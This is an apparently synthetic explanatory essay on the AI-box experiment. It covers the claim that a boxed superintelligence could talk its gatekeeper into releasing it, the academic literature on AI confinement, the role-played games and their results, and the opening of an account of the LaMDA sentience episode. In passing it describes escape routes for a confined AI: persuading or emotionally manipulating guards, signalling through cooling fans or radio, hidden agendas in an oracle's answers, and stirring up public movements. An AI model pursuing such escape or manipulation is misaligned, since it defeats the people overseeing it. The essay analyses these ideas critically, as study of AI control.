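# The AI-box experiment's persuasion claim compared with real chatbot episodes

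## The claim that a boxed AI could talk its way out

The AI-box experiment is a thought experiment about the safety of very capable AI, and also a role-playing game based on it. An AI box confines an AI to isolated hardware, with only a narrow channel, such as text, to the outside. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that no such box would hold a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, because it would persuade its human guard to let it out. He played the AI in several games against human guards to show that this was possible. Since 2022 real chatbots have led people to believe in them, campaign for them and sometimes act for them, though none of these chatbots was a superintelligence in a box. How far these episodes bear on Yudkowsky's claim depends on exactly what the claim was, which is less obvious than its fame suggests.

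### The box and its human part

Boxing an AI is an ordinary engineering precaution. If nobody can tell in advance whether a powerful system is safe, its makers can run it on sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, and open the box only when they are satisfied that it is safe. Boxing is usually paired with an oracle, an AI that answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world. A box makes most systems less useful, but it limits an oracle little, because answering questions may require no outside contact. The idea still had serious supporters in 2019, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended that, if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers, and not build general-purpose agents.

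Yudkowsky set out his objection in 2002 as a dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware. The other grants that this might hold a dumber-than-human AI, but says that a "transhuman" one (the early term for a superintelligence) would convince its keepers to release it, however secure the box, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker does not see how even such an AI could talk him into releasing it if he did not want to, and the second answers that the AI would make him want to. When the first insists that he can always say no, the second proposes an experiment in which they play the AI and its keeper in a private chat.

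The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the boxed AI and can release it. The box claim is that a superintelligence could persuade the gatekeeper to release it through text alone, even if the gatekeeper had resolved not to.

### Six arguments and their escape routes

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this worry before the dialogue was written. He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

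At that ratio, a year inside lasts about 32 seconds outside. While a keeper spends five minutes on a page of output, the prisoner has nine and a half years to plan the next one. But because the keeper reads at human speed, the prisoner gets very little feedback in each of those years. Vinge doubted that speed alone would give a dog's mind any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman. The prisoner in his house has that kind of mind, in effect the reader's own sped up, and already knows how its masters think.

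The masters in Vinge's scenario never decide to free their captive, either. They follow advice that looks good in itself but also happens to free the captive. A gatekeeper's vow never to open the box doesn't protect against this kind of trick.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the fullest chain of reasoning in 2010. He considered the strictest box he could think of, a simulated world in which AI systems develop and from which no information leaks, and argued that it would fail. A system that nobody observes is useless, and observing it already lets information out. The people who run the simulation will presumably also have some way to give the systems more access, to the internet or to robot bodies, since many of the benefits depend on it. A system that can talk to those people can tell them that, if freed, it would cure diseases, end poverty and save people who will otherwise die in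 the coming days. A superintelligence can also reverse-engineer human psychology to find out which messages lead people to grant access. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence will get out if it communicates with people and wants to leave.

Chalmers then argued that refusing to talk to the AI would not be enough. A superintelligence that has read human texts can model its observers and behave in ways that lead them to let it out, even if they only watch. Its keepers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, including through quirks in the design of the simulated world. He called a leakproof box unattainable, but he expected better prospects with early, weaker systems and thought a virtual world almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

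The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy approached Chalmers's problem as one of computer security. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem", reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm while people gain some benefit from the AI. Some of the escape routes use hardware. A system with access only to its own machine might signal to a sympathiser by varying the speed of its cooling fans, or transmit radio by moving electrons through its circuits. The remedies are also technical, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer that hides the real one from the program) and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio).

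Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, applied the same scrutiny to the oracle and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, noted that people remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering (getting past security by working on people's trust), and dependence on the oracle. People who follow an oracle's advice on everything have given it control, even if it never leaves the box.

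Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as one kind of "capability control", useful only as a supplement to giving the AI safe goals. Bostrom worried that an oracle might slant its answers to draw people into a hidden agenda. He suggested running several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all the oracles agree, which he thought would help slightly.

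These works therefore differ in how much they rely on persuasion. Yudkowsky's claim rests on it entirely. Chalmers treats it as the main escape route and manipulation through mere behaviour as a secondary one. Armstrong and Bostrom count susceptibility to it among several human weaknesses, Yampolskiy writes about confinement as a whole, and Vinge's example does not depend on persuasion. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describe two main routes by which an oracle could plausibly get out, either by tricking or convincing its controllers or through the side effects of its answers. Someone who rejects the box claim would still have to answer most of this literature. Conversely, an AI's escape through a software flaw would not show that Yudkowsky was right that people can be talked into releasing one.

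### Five parts

The box claim packs together five assertions, and an episode can support one of them while it contradicts another.

| Part of the box claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text is enough | A keeper releases the AI after reading nothing but text | Keepers yield only where the AI also has a voice, a face, money or tools |
| 2. A person resolved to refuse can be moved | Someone who committed to refusing beforehand reverses the decision | Everyone who yields was willing or undecided at the start |
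| 3. This takes more than human intelligence | Human persuaders and weaker systems fail where a stronger system succeeds | A human, or a quite limited chatbot, gets the same result |
| 4. The AI wants release and works for it | The system raises its release unprompted and changes its approach after a refusal | The user raises the idea and the system goes along |
| 5. Release is one voluntary act by one person | One person who holds the key knowingly opens the box | Release takes several people, or comes about by theft, error or side effect |

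The third part means that if a human role-player or a chatbot with poor judgement can get out of the box, people are less secure than Yudkowsky's first speaker supposed. The danger is then greater than the claim implies, but superintelligence is no longer needed to explain it.

In the fourth part, an AI "wants" release if its output steers towards release over the length of a conversation and finds another way when one is blocked, whether or not the AI feels anything. The usual reason to expect this of an oracle is that leaving the box would help it achieve its goals, by giving it more computing resources and perhaps control over which questions people ask it. That reason applies to a system whose goals extend beyond the present answer. Chalmers's conclusion depends on the same condition, since his superintelligence leaves if it wants to.

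The fifth part comes from the rules of the game. Yudkowsky stipulated a single gatekeeper with both the power and the recognised right to open the box. He remarked that a real AI might escape lax security by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but set that aside as a different question. In practice, the risk from the same persuasive power depends greatly on how many people can open the box and whether they must act together. Suppose each of ten keyholders would independently yield with a probability of 10%. If any one of them can open the box, the chance that it opens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten must turn their keys together, the chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The second figure is probably too low, since an argument that works on one engineer may well work on her colleagues.

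### Some words, the right words, most people

People who argue about the claim often mean different things by "it could persuade you". For example, they may mean that the AI could persuade one particular gatekeeper, such as an engineer who has promised to refuse.

It would be surprising if no text could persuade the gatekeeper to let the AI out. A thousand-word message drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words can take 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Some of these would convince her that her family is in danger, or that opening the box will prevent a catastrophe.

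Even if such a text exists, the AI might not find it among the enormous number of possible texts. Trial and error is hopeless, because a conversation allows few attempts and a bad one puts the gatekeeper on her guard. The AI would have to test texts on a model of her instead, but it would learn little about her through a text channel beyond what she types. Chalmers tries to fill this gap by asserting that a superintelligence will find it straightforward to reverse-engineer human psychology, but nobody has examined a mind of that kind.

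A third claim is that most gatekeepers would yield, and a single success is weak evidence for it. The engineer may have been tired, curious, or unusually open to a particular argument. The claim matters less if many people can each release the AI, because it has to persuade only the most susceptible one. But if its makers have chosen a single gatekeeper for stubbornness, its escape depends on something close to the third claim being true.

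### Two bad inferences

Yudkowsky's first speaker reasons that nothing an AI could say would change his mind, because he cannot imagine anything that would. But he has already weighed and rejected the arguments he can imagine in full, and the dangerous ones would be those he has not thought of. Nearly everybody has at some time changed their mind for a reason they had not foreseen. If many people tried for years to write the winning message and none of their attempts moved anyone, that would be evidence for his view, though mainly about messages that humans can find.

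The first speaker makes a better argument in passing, which is that he can always just say no. A stronger chess player can force mate whatever the weaker one does, but no text can force a gatekeeper to press a key. The second speaker responds only by offering to run the experiment, though he said earlier in the dialogue that the AI would make the gatekeeper want to let it out. On that view, the AI only has to remove the gatekeeper's wish to refuse, not the ability. That is fair, but it makes the whole dispute a question about human psychology, which reasoning about the AI's power does little to settle.

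The opposite inference, that an AI far more intelligent than any human could persuade anyone, assumes that every resolved person has some message that would change their mind within the time allowed. Whether that is true depends on people, however intelligent the AI is. An AI that understood the gatekeeper perfectly might learn only that nothing would work. Similarly, no intellect can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, because the game has no winning strategy against correct play. A large gap in intelligence also does not always lead to persuasion. Humans control dogs with food, leads and long training, not argument.

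The gatekeeper may still be vulnerable. Swindlers and cult recruiters, with ordinary human abilities, already persuade people who would have sworn they were immune. There is good reason to think people's resistance has limits, but no proof that an AI could overcome every gatekeeper's resistance through text alone.

Yudkowsky called the positions on both sides "very strong" claims. The first is that a transhuman mind can take over a human mind through text. The second is that the speaker cannot imagine how such a mind could persuade him once he has decided. A gatekeeper who makes the second claim and then gives in undermines it without establishing the first.

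### How the claim hardened

The 2002 page is inconsistent about how certain the outcome is. It says in one line that the AI "would just convince you", and a few lines later that it can "probably" take over a human mind. The author called the results of the games strictly anecdotal evidence. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible* drops the "probably" and gives the standard reply that a superintelligence will simply persuade you, if it does not do something more creative. Chalmers cited the games in a footnote as "experiments". In the technology press, BetaNews' *AI to humanity* (2015) described the AI-box experiment as an argument that containing a superhuman AI is an act of folly.

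The clearest example of the claim hardening comes from astronomy. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) asks whether people could safely open a complex message from extraterrestrials. In its example, the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions, and its keepers run the AI in a box on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs standing by. The paper says current research indicates that "even well-designed boxes are useless" and that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to persuade or trick its keepers into releasing it.

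They gave two references for this. One is the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, a conceptual analysis of ways to control an oracle. The other is a whole book, *Security solutions for hyperconnectivity and the Internet of things* (2017), edited by Dawson, Eltayeb and Omar, whose topics, according to the publisher, include blackhole attacks and civil aviation. They most likely meant the chapter by Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*. If so, both references have the same first author, Armstrong, who did not call boxes useless. The chapter's abstract describes oracles as "not particularly safe" but "still strictly safer than general AIs". Armstrong's 2013 paper makes the same comparison and adds that keepers can use many extra layers of precaution. The citations turned reasoned doubt about a safeguard into a research finding that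 the safeguard fails.

Hippke and Learned also give their own reasons, which are more interesting than the citation. Their AI begins with trade, offering a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, and once the keepers accept, there is no clear point at which to stop. At night it speaks to a guard whose daughter is dying. Somebody leaks the secret, and a public movement, perhaps a cult, forms to free the AI on religious or philosophical grounds. A democratic government then has to keep the AI confined against the wishes of its own voters. This account no longer includes the fifth part of the box claim, because the AI doesn't need to win over one resolute gatekeeper if the public is pressing for its release.

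The paper's last step is to argue that if the chance of escape is above zero in any single period, the AI will be free at some point. That holds if the chance stays above some fixed level greater than zero. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of an escape within twenty years is 88%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if the keepers learn and the yearly risk halves each year from the same 10%, the total chance of escape over all future time levels off at about 19%, so a risk above zero in every period does not by itself make escape certain. The paper's conclusion is milder than its premise, since it puts the overall risk as very small and strongly encourages people to read an incoming message.

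### What real chatbots are

These arguments all concern an imagined machine, whereas the chatbots in the real episodes run on language models. A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing, and its developers usually then train it further to converse. Its training therefore includes, from the start, the kind of material that Chalmers wanted to keep from a boxed system. That writing also includes many stories in which machines long to be free and plead for release, so a model can produce such a plea fluently.

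A language model's persona is the character it presents in conversation. The developer's instructions and everything the user has typed so far shape that persona, so the same model can be a dry assistant in one conversation and a captive spirit in another. This makes the fourth part of the box claim hard to judge from a transcript. A persona's pleas for freedom may be evidence of a goal the system also pursues in other conversations, or they may be part of a role that ends with the chat.

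Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. One source is training that rewards the answers people like. In the AI-box claim, the AI persuades a gatekeeper who is trying to resist. With a sycophantic chatbot, the user can start the process by hinting that the model might be conscious. The model repeats the hint as a confident statement, and the user takes that as confirmation. A person can become thoroughly convinced this way without the model planning it.

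## The role-played AI-box games

No chatbot in 2002 could argue for its own release for two hours, so anyone testing the box claim needed a human to play the AI. The gatekeeper in these games has no real AI to let out, so they lose at most some money and pride by giving in.

### The protocol

Yudkowsky and his first two gatekeepers agreed on only two rules: to talk for at least two hours and not to reveal the conversation. He wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for later players. He says he had voluntarily kept to the AI player's rules and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier. The first two gatekeepers therefore had more freedom than later ones, but outsiders have only his word that he followed the AI player's rules before he wrote them down.

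Under the protocol, the AI player can lie, plead, and promise or threaten anything within the fiction, but cannot offer a real bribe or make a real threat. The only real money involved is the handicap, Yudkowsky's term for a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in reply to some other question, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology device, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape.

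The AI player decides how every test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players treat the cure as genuine. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the gatekeeper finds. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. But the gatekeeper can disregard all of this and answer every argument with a plain no, argue illogically or drop out of character, as long as they keep talking until the time is up.

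| Rule | Side it helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The AI player can offer or threaten nothing real | Gatekeeper | Fictional fortunes and disasters are easy to ignore |
| Only a knowing, voluntary release counts | Gatekeeper | Trickery and side effects, both open to a real AI, win nothing |
| The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none | Gatekeeper | A gatekeeper can lose every argument and still win the game |
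| The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules | Gatekeeper | A loophole works only if the gatekeeper accepts it |
| The AI player dictates test results | AI player | The gatekeeper cannot catch the AI in a lie by checking |
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time | AI player | The gatekeeper cannot simply walk away |
| One gatekeeper decides without consulting anyone | AI player | No colleague can object |
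| Both players keep the conversation secret | Mostly the AI player | The AI player can use cruel or embarrassing material, and later gatekeepers cannot prepare for it |

The rules that help the AI player matter only if the gatekeeper takes the conversation seriously. A gatekeeper who types "no" every few minutes for two hours will win. Yudkowsky did not intend the game to be fair. He wrote that the players are trying to resolve a disputed question, and that finding one side has no chance is a legitimate answer. Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, suggested running the game as a role-playing scenario, perhaps with his own gaming group. Yudkowsky asked people to label such sessions as role-playing, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning.

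### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with a handicap of $10, and David McFadzean in July, with a handicap of $20. Both let the AI out. Before his game, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but did not think this proved anything. He told Yudkowsky that he could not imagine what even a transhuman AI could say to get him to release it. Yudkowsky has never explained how he persuaded them, except to say that there was no clever trick.

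His policy was to play only against people who wanted to contain a superintelligence in a box and could not imagine how it would persuade them to release it. He relaxed this policy when people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. They seemed to him curious rather than convinced, but the money tempted him, and he played three of them after checking that they could afford to lose. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

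Three wins in five games is a success rate of 60%, but five games are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. A player with a true win rate of 15% would win three or more games out of five about one time in forty, and a player with a true rate of 95% would win three or fewer about as often. The calculation also assumes that the number of games was fixed beforehand, but Yudkowsky stopped because he was losing.

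He won both games in which he stood to pay a few dollars, but only one of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to pay thousands. Five games are too few to show whether gatekeepers hold out more when giving in would cost them money. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this favorable to the low-stakes games if the stakes made no difference. In that case, the three wins could fall among the five games in ten equally likely ways. Both low-stakes games are wins in three of those ten, so the one-sided p-value is 0.3. Even if he had lost all three high-stakes games, the p-value would have been 0.1, so no result from five games divided this way could have met the usual 5% standard.

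The gatekeepers' attitudes also differed between the expensive games and the cheap ones. The earlier gatekeepers had said they could not imagine being persuaded, while the later ones mostly wanted to see what would happen. The later gatekeeper who lost wrote afterward that he had gone in meaning to be indifferent to the stakes because he was interested in the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win, whether money or status. If his game counts as a low-stakes one, Yudkowsky won all three low-stakes games and neither of the two high-stakes ones, and the p-value falls to 0.1. But that figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the games were regrouped after the results were known.

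If the reports are honest, the five games are hard to reconcile with the view that a determined gatekeeper practically never gives in. If such a gatekeeper gave in only once in a hundred games, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about one in 100,000. The games provide little evidence of how often gatekeepers do give in, however. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left it to readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

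### Later players

Most of the later games that players have described were between members of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded. The table lists the main ones. In each, the AI player asked for release, and the gatekeeper could release only a fictional AI.

| AI player and gatekeeper | Money | Length | Result | Evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage and SoundLogic, 2013 | $20 to play, $40 more if the AI won | Not stated | Released | A former opponent read the log |
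| Tuxedage and Alexei, 2013 | $300 to play, $750 more if the AI won | 2½ hours | Kept in | Both players' accounts |
| Tuxedage and an anonymous gatekeeper, 2013 | The same | 5 hours | Kept in | Alexei read the log |
| pinkgothic and Tarwedge, 2015 | None mentioned | 2 hours 32 minutes | Released | A published log with a gap |
| Ra and Datawitch, about 2024 | None | About 4 hours | Released | The gatekeeper's account |
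| An unnamed AI player and an anonymous gatekeeper | None mentioned | 2 hours 20 minutes | Kept in | The AI player's account |

Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in early 2013, but came away thinking that winning was far easier than most people assume. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes how he then set out to prove it and won two games. He played one of them as gatekeeper, and persuaded the AI player, Fjoelsvider, to give up after 80 minutes and stay in the box.

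Tuxedage's other win was as the AI, against SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as gatekeeper. Tuxedage studied his opponent beforehand and prepared a long script of emotional and logical appeals tailored to him. He had also changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to answer and could not do other things during the game, which helped the AI. SoundLogic first put his chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about earlier games. His estimate of the chance that an oracle AI could persuade him rose from 30% to at least 99%. When readers later asked whether he still stood by the release, he said no, but he thought he had gone through something more like a phase than a momentary lapse. With a real box, he would have changed his mind too late, unless there was a delay between his decision and the opening of the box.

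Tuxedage then played two more games to find out whether he had been skilful or lucky, and lost both. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had worried that an AI player who controlled the backstory could invent facts that made release the only sensible choice, so the two agreed that the gatekeeper would decide such facts. Alexei held out, but said he had come close to losing and would have lost under the original rules. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, used them to mislead him, and recognised his main technique just before it would have worked. This suggests that people can learn to resist a method once they know about it, an advantage gatekeepers lose when methods are kept secret.

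Before these two games, Tuxedage had put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%. He gave the first estimate before agreeing to the rule change. If both figures had been right and the games independent, he would have had a 1.5% chance of losing both. His opponents had put his chances at 2% and below 1%. Both won, but they came away convinced that he could beat most people. He wondered whether they were rationalising the price they had paid to play. He later won another game and gave his record as three wins and three losses, which seems to include his win as gatekeeper.

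The most informative account is pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), because both players agreed to publish the log. The two had role-played together for years. Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, put his chance of losing at 0%, since he intended to keep the AI in by any means. He spent most of the session asking questions to use up the time. Pinkgothic's AI appealed to his compassion for a confined mind, and he eventually ran out of replies and let it out. Afterwards he put the chance that a real oracle could persuade him at 90%, up from 25%.

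A few details complicate this result. pinkgothic had announced at the start that the AI would lose after two and a half hours, but Tarwedge, who had not looked at the clock, released it two minutes past that limit. The standard rules allow a game to continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. Tarwedge's computer also restarted during the session, and the players reconstructed the missing part of the log from memory. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague who reviewed the session, counted it as a win, but she noted that the players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which may have made the gatekeeper more trusting. pinkgothic thought the win was due more to chance than to skill, and did not expect the same appeal to work on everyone.

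In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes losing to a housemate, Ra, about four hours into the game. Datawitch had at first seen no point in playing because losing seemed impossible. Datawitch does not reveal what Ra said. The game strengthened Datawitch's existing belief that a superintelligence could get out of any box, but it mainly changed Datawitch's view of ordinary people, who now seemed capable of much more persuasion than before. No money was at stake, and the players did not announce the game publicly beforehand, though Datawitch had told some friends.

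AI players have also written about their losses. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* describes bluffing about a computer program while still recruiting a gatekeeper, then losing. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. Proposals were illegal to test or had to be checked with somebody else, and time ran out. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had let it release nanobots into the atmosphere. Under the protocol this was still a loss because nobody had voluntarily released the AI, although a real AI with that much access would hardly have needed to be released.

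### Secrecy and the suspicion of collusion

Yudkowsky said in July 2002 that he kept the conversations secret so that people could not read them and decide that they would not have been persuaded. Privacy also affects the game. Datawitch said things to Ra that would have been unwelcome on a public forum, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who expects an audience also has more reason to hold out, to avoid becoming known for giving in.

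But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether a release is evidence for the persuasion claim. The AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, or the two might have agreed to fake the result. Yudkowsky replied to an early version of this objection that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and must announce the release personally, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. He thought that getting this consent would itself show something. His reply answers the worry that the AI player cheats alone, but it is a much weaker answer to the worry that the two players cooperate, since someone who agrees to fake a result has not shown that they would open a real box.

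Some sceptics suspect specifically that the gatekeepers gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. An AI player could argue that a surprising release would make people take the problem seriously, and a sympathetic gatekeeper might agree. Yudkowsky has denied breaking the spirit of the game, but sceptics point out that he would deny it either way. The protocol may not even forbid this argument. It bars the AI player from offering "real-world considerations", but the gatekeeper, who has by then accepted the argument, decides what counts as one.

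The money at stake is only a weak safeguard against collusion. The first two gatekeepers gave up $10 and $20, which would be a small price for publicity. SoundLogic paid $40 for losing, and Tuxedage gave all the proceeds to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, to show that he was not secretly returning the money. The donation makes collusion for profit less likely, but a gatekeeper who wanted to help the institute would hardly have minded losing the money.

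The published game is better evidence against this suspicion. In pinkgothic's account, the appeal that moved Tarwedge was part of the fiction and had nothing to do with publicity. This shows that a gatekeeper can yield for other reasons, but not what happened in Yudkowsky's games. Pinkgothic's readers reacted partly as Yudkowsky had predicted. One wrote that someone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper did, but found the account convincing about what other people would do. Another still could not believe the result, but accepted that it seemed to be real.

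A reader of Datawitch's account proposed a compromise: a trusted third party would read the log and publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper or used an argument about publicity. Tuxedage had already done something similar, but his third-party readers were former opponents from the same small community. They vouched only in general terms that the players had followed the rules and the spirit of the game.

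### Willing players and fictional stakes

The people who play are not typical of the people who might guard a real AI. Most belong to a community that already worries about superintelligence, and several gatekeepers played because they wanted to learn how anyone could lose. That curiosity keeps a person listening when it would be safer to stop. Yudkowsky had good reason to play people who said they could not imagine being persuaded, since he wanted to show that they were wrong, but this selection makes the games a poor guide to how often a trained guard would give in. One reader of Tuxedage's report vaguely remembered a series of games with players from outside the community, in which everyone but one religious objector released the AI, but called this memory "extremely fallible".

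Nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. Several readers of Datawitch's account said they had won easily as gatekeepers, and one suggested that people rarely write up a result they think was predictable. When Tuxedage beat SoundLogic, he knew of almost no other AI players who had won, though he said many games had been played. The published releases show that an AI player can win, but the release rate among published games is probably higher than the rate among all games.

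Some gatekeepers have offered to bet that they would hold out. A reader of Datawitch's account offered to bet between $10,000 and $100,000, at odds of ten to one in favour of the AI player. An AI player with more than a 9% chance of winning would profit from this bet on average. But AI players are scarce, which makes the offer a weaker test. Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and pinkgothic all found playing the AI distressing or exhausting. Tuxedage eventually raised his price to $3,000 a game, plus another $3,000 if he won, hoping nobody would pay it.

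Within days of the second game, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney called the games fascinating but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they had imagined would happen if they gave in (Finney, 2002, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*). He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper publicly before a game and offer reasons to keep the AI in. A change of mind would then be more impressive, because everyone could see what had changed. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his protocol page. Tuxedage and pinkgothic later asked their gatekeepers about motives and expectations before playing, but these questions came from the AI player and did little to strengthen the gatekeepers' reasons for refusing.

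It isn't clear whether fictional stakes make a gatekeeper easier or harder to persuade. A gatekeeper in a game knows that no dangerous AI will get loose, so saying yes does almost no harm. They also know that no cancer patients will die if they say no. In a discussion titled *AI box role plays*, one participant argued that a real gatekeeper would be harder to persuade because the situation matters. Another replied that a real gatekeeper could come to believe that releasing the AI was the better choice, while a role-player who only wants to win will ignore the consequences. A real AI that could cure diseases would give its gatekeeper a strong, legitimate reason to release it, and the game removes most of that reason along with the danger.

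Prisons offer a comparison with real stakes. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky could persuade a prison guard to free him within a few hours, and finds the game results suspect for that reason. Guards do seem to release prisoners voluntarily very rarely, even when the prisoner is more intelligent than the guard. But a guard has no right to free anyone and risks dismissal and prosecution for doing so, whereas the protocol gives the gatekeeper the right to open the box. The prison comparison is therefore better evidence about how to run a box than about how well an individual can resist persuasion. It suggests that the person who talks to the AI should not be entitled to release it.

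### No one to ask, and no superintelligence

Someone facing a real boxed AI could stop and get advice. A reader of the frustrated AI player's account said he would probably respond to much of what a real AI told him by saying that it sounded plausible, and that he would think about it overnight and ask some other smart people. The protocol rules this out. The gatekeeper may invent advice from friends and require the AI to answer it, but may not talk to them, and the AI player can reduce a night's thought to one typed line. The clearest sign that this matters is that SoundLogic no longer agreed with his decision after a fair bit of thought.

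Yudkowsky listed variants that would address this, including a committee whose members must all agree and one whose members can tell one another about secret approaches. He left these to others because he lacked the time to run them. The restriction was reasonable in 2002, because he was answering people who proposed to keep an AI boxed until it had convinced them that it was friendly. But it means the games test the weakest sensible way of guarding an AI.

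The last objection is that no superintelligence took part. This seems at first to make the AI player's wins stronger evidence, since a far more capable mind should do at least as well as a human. Datawitch pointed out that a real superintelligence would have more speed and knowledge, and could go on for eight hours every day. By the same reasoning, a loss shows only that a particular human failed, so the game can provide evidence for the box claim but almost none against it.

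People who play the AI also have advantages that a boxed AI might lack. Ra shared a home with the gatekeeper, pinkgothic had years of practice with Tarwedge, and Tuxedage researched SoundLogic before their game. A carefully boxed AI would know only what its keepers let in, and could not decide the results of their tests. So a human's success in the game does not guarantee that a superintelligence would succeed under stricter conditions.

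The wins also count against the third part of the box claim, that getting out takes more than human intelligence, if Russell, McFadzean and Tarwedge would have acted the same way with a real AI. One reader of pinkgothic's account set the requirement even lower, saying that an AI would not have to be superintelligent for someone to let it out. It would only have to be intelligent enough for people to accept that it was sentient, and not seem obviously evil.

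## LaMDA and Blake Lemoine, 2022

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. He had talked to it for months and introduced it to a lawyer. He soon lost his job. Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box experiments, he was dealing with a real machine and had a career at stake.

### From a bias test to a dismissal

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a language model that Google had trained on dialogue but not released to the public. KTVZ's *No, Google’s AI is not sentient* quotes Google as saying that LaMDA could converse freely about "a seemingly endless number of topics". According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the software rated possible replies and returned the highest-rated one, and it could use a separate search system to improve its factual accuracy. Google staff talked to it through an internal demo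 page, where it appeared under labelled personas.

Lemoine had worked at Google since 2015 and, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), belonged to its Responsible AI group. From autumn 2021 he tested LaMDA for bias. In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), he describes asking it to finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changing the man's age or ethnicity and comparing the endings. He also asked it to play a religious officiant in different places, to see whether its choice of religion reflected local practice or the prevalence of Christianity online. When he asked about Israel, where any single answer would show a bias, LaMDA claimed to serve "the one true religion, the Jedi order". Lemoine thought it was using humour to defuse a question that made it uncomfortable.

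Lemoine kept talking to LaMDA outside the assignment. In Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), he says he did so for his "own personal edification", to see what it would say about religion, and that "one day it told me it had a soul". Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, asked himself who he was to tell God where souls could go. He eventually exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA, according to CNN (2022).

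On 28 March 2022 Lemoine held four conversations with a persona labelled "OG LaMDA", and a collaborator at Google held five more two days later. They edited these into an interview, which formed the core of a confidential memo titled *Is LaMDA Sentient?* Lemoine took the matter to Google's executives, and he says that a vice president laughed at him. The dispute soon involved religion as well. AI and Faith describes a 2 June post on religious discrimination at Google and an 11 June post in which he accused a few executives of deciding how to treat LaMDA's claims about its soul and rights based on their own faith. Mind Matters News (2022) reported that his last conversation with LaMDA was on 6 June. Google put him on paid leave at about that time.

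Google probably suspended Lemoine before he published the interview, although several news reports give the reverse order. The Washington Post broke the story on Saturday 11 June and, according to Kahn (2022) in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, already described him as suspended. Pasanek dates the online interview to the same day. Lemoine therefore seems to have published it after losing access to LaMDA, when he had less to lose at Google. Google dismissed him on 22 July. Its statement, quoted in The National (2022), called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said that he had persistently violated employment and data security policies.

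### The interview as persuasion

Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient before the interview began, so the interview does not show how he came to that belief. In it, he uses LaMDA's answers to try to persuade his colleagues.

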